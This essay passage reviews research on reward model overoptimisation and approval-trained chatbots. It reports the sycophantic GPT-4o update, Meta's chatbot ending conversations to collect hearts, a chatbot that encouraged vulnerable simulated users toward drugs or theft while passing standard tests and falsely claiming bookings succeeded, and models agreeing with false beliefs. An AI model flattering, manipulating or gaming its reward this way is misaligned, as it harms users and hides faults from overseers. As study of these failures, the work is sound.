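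The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. The gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the proxy. (Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the proxy chooses among about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and then tested it with up to 60,000.

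Random noise in the proxy wouldn't produce this fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed a bell curve, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the gold score. If the gold score and the noise varied equally, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise was of some other kind or something else caused the fall.

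This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a search can make a learned score diverge from what it is supposed to measure. Hibbard could reply that larger proxies and more labels both improved the results. A language model with 6 billion parameters also overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. That counts against the idea that a more capable machine will always exploit its recognizer more, but a fivefold difference in size is a weak basis for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

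Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, using GPT-4 in place of the people. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation.

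Hibbard's recognizer was supposed to keep learning from people, so it matters how much additional labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%.

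They also proved a ceiling on the gain for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is how far the answers may move from the original model's, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given question. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons. When K exceeds what the data can support, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

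This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a recognizer with more of the same labels. But the simplified model treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of the others, and Aouad and colleagues chose their comparisons in advance. Hibbard's machine would have kept learning from people's reactions to whatever it was doing at the time. A few labels on its newest counterfeits might help more than thousands on ordinary cases, as long as people could still supply them. Aouad and colleagues left collecting such labels to later work. They also used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the scores.

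### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, including harmful ones.

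The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

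Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped train the model. The Army researchers in the tank story made a similar mistake when they tested their network on photos taken on the same days as the training photos. To that extent, the episode supports Yudkowsky's warning that early success could mislead programmers about what a machine had learned.

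The events after the update's release favour Hibbard's side of the dispute. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. People noticed the counterfeit and corrected it, and the model had no way to stop them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, the same remedy Hibbard had proposed in 2004.

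### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

An experiment at Meta shows more clearly what an approval signal does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot using this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight given to the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

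| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | (baseline) | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means users gave them to about 0.128% of messages instead of 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for that increase and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one.

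In the training data, users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot most heavily optimised for hearts learned this pattern and began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

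The reward model had looked very reliable before this. Across ten earlier chatbots, none trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. The new chatbot still picked up a superficial habit that went with hearts.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats an old reply from Hibbard and Loosemore, that a machine is hardly intelligent if it reduces happiness to a count of smileys. Meta's chatbot had 70 billion parameters and could hold a sensible conversation, but this general competence didn't prevent a silly error about the goal. Training it to earn hearts from users made it say needless goodbyes. The case differs from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the machine no longer needs people at all. The hearts came from real people, who were pleased more often than before. Han and colleagues also found the problem by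 reading the chatbot's replies, and a lower weight on hearts was enough to avoid the repeated goodbyes.

### Targeting the users who can be fooled

Williams and colleagues tested more harmful ways to win approval, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its makers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some rated it higher if it encouraged them to give in.

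The chatbot learned to encourage these users even when they made up only 2% of all users, while giving everyone else ordinary, sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because they didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

Neither of the two remedies tested was reliable. Mixing in other safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

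This is the closest of these results to Yudkowsky's "silent kill", since programmers who looked at typical conversations would have found nothing wrong. Training rewarded different replies to different users, so the chatbot didn't need a plan to deceive the programmers. The result depends on how realistic the simulated users were. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions, a milder form of the same problem.

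### When more pressure makes a model more truthful

Optimising for approval doesn't always increase flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In the idealised form of this training, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(βr(y))

where r(y) is its score and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. At β = 1, it will agree 40% of the time, and at β = 3, 83%. If corrections score 1 point more, the same two settings reduce agreement to 8% and 1%. Optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward model favours.

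Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

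The preference for agreement probably starts with people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data that found people are more likely to prefer an answer if it matches the user's views. The reward model learns this bias, and training amplifies it.

These results support Hibbard and Yudkowsky about equally. On most of the questions, the learned score favoured the truth, and optimising harder for it helped, as Hibbard would have hoped. On a large minority, it favoured agreement with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and proved that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 20%. But developers would need a program to detect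 such agreement, and the researchers warn that a model trained against it might learn to exploit its errors. Yudkowsky had made the same objection when Hibbard added a reward for human agreement.

### People who approve of what harms them

Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

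Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic-style training would use to score replies. It was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more harmful reply. This shows that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that training on approval caused the behaviour in these conversations. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a machine.

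Long-term feedback, the remedy that both Hibbard and OpenAI favoured, would catch only some of this harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Later ratings would probably reflect that regret. Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret and kept believing the theories, so they might well have said later that Claude had helped them.
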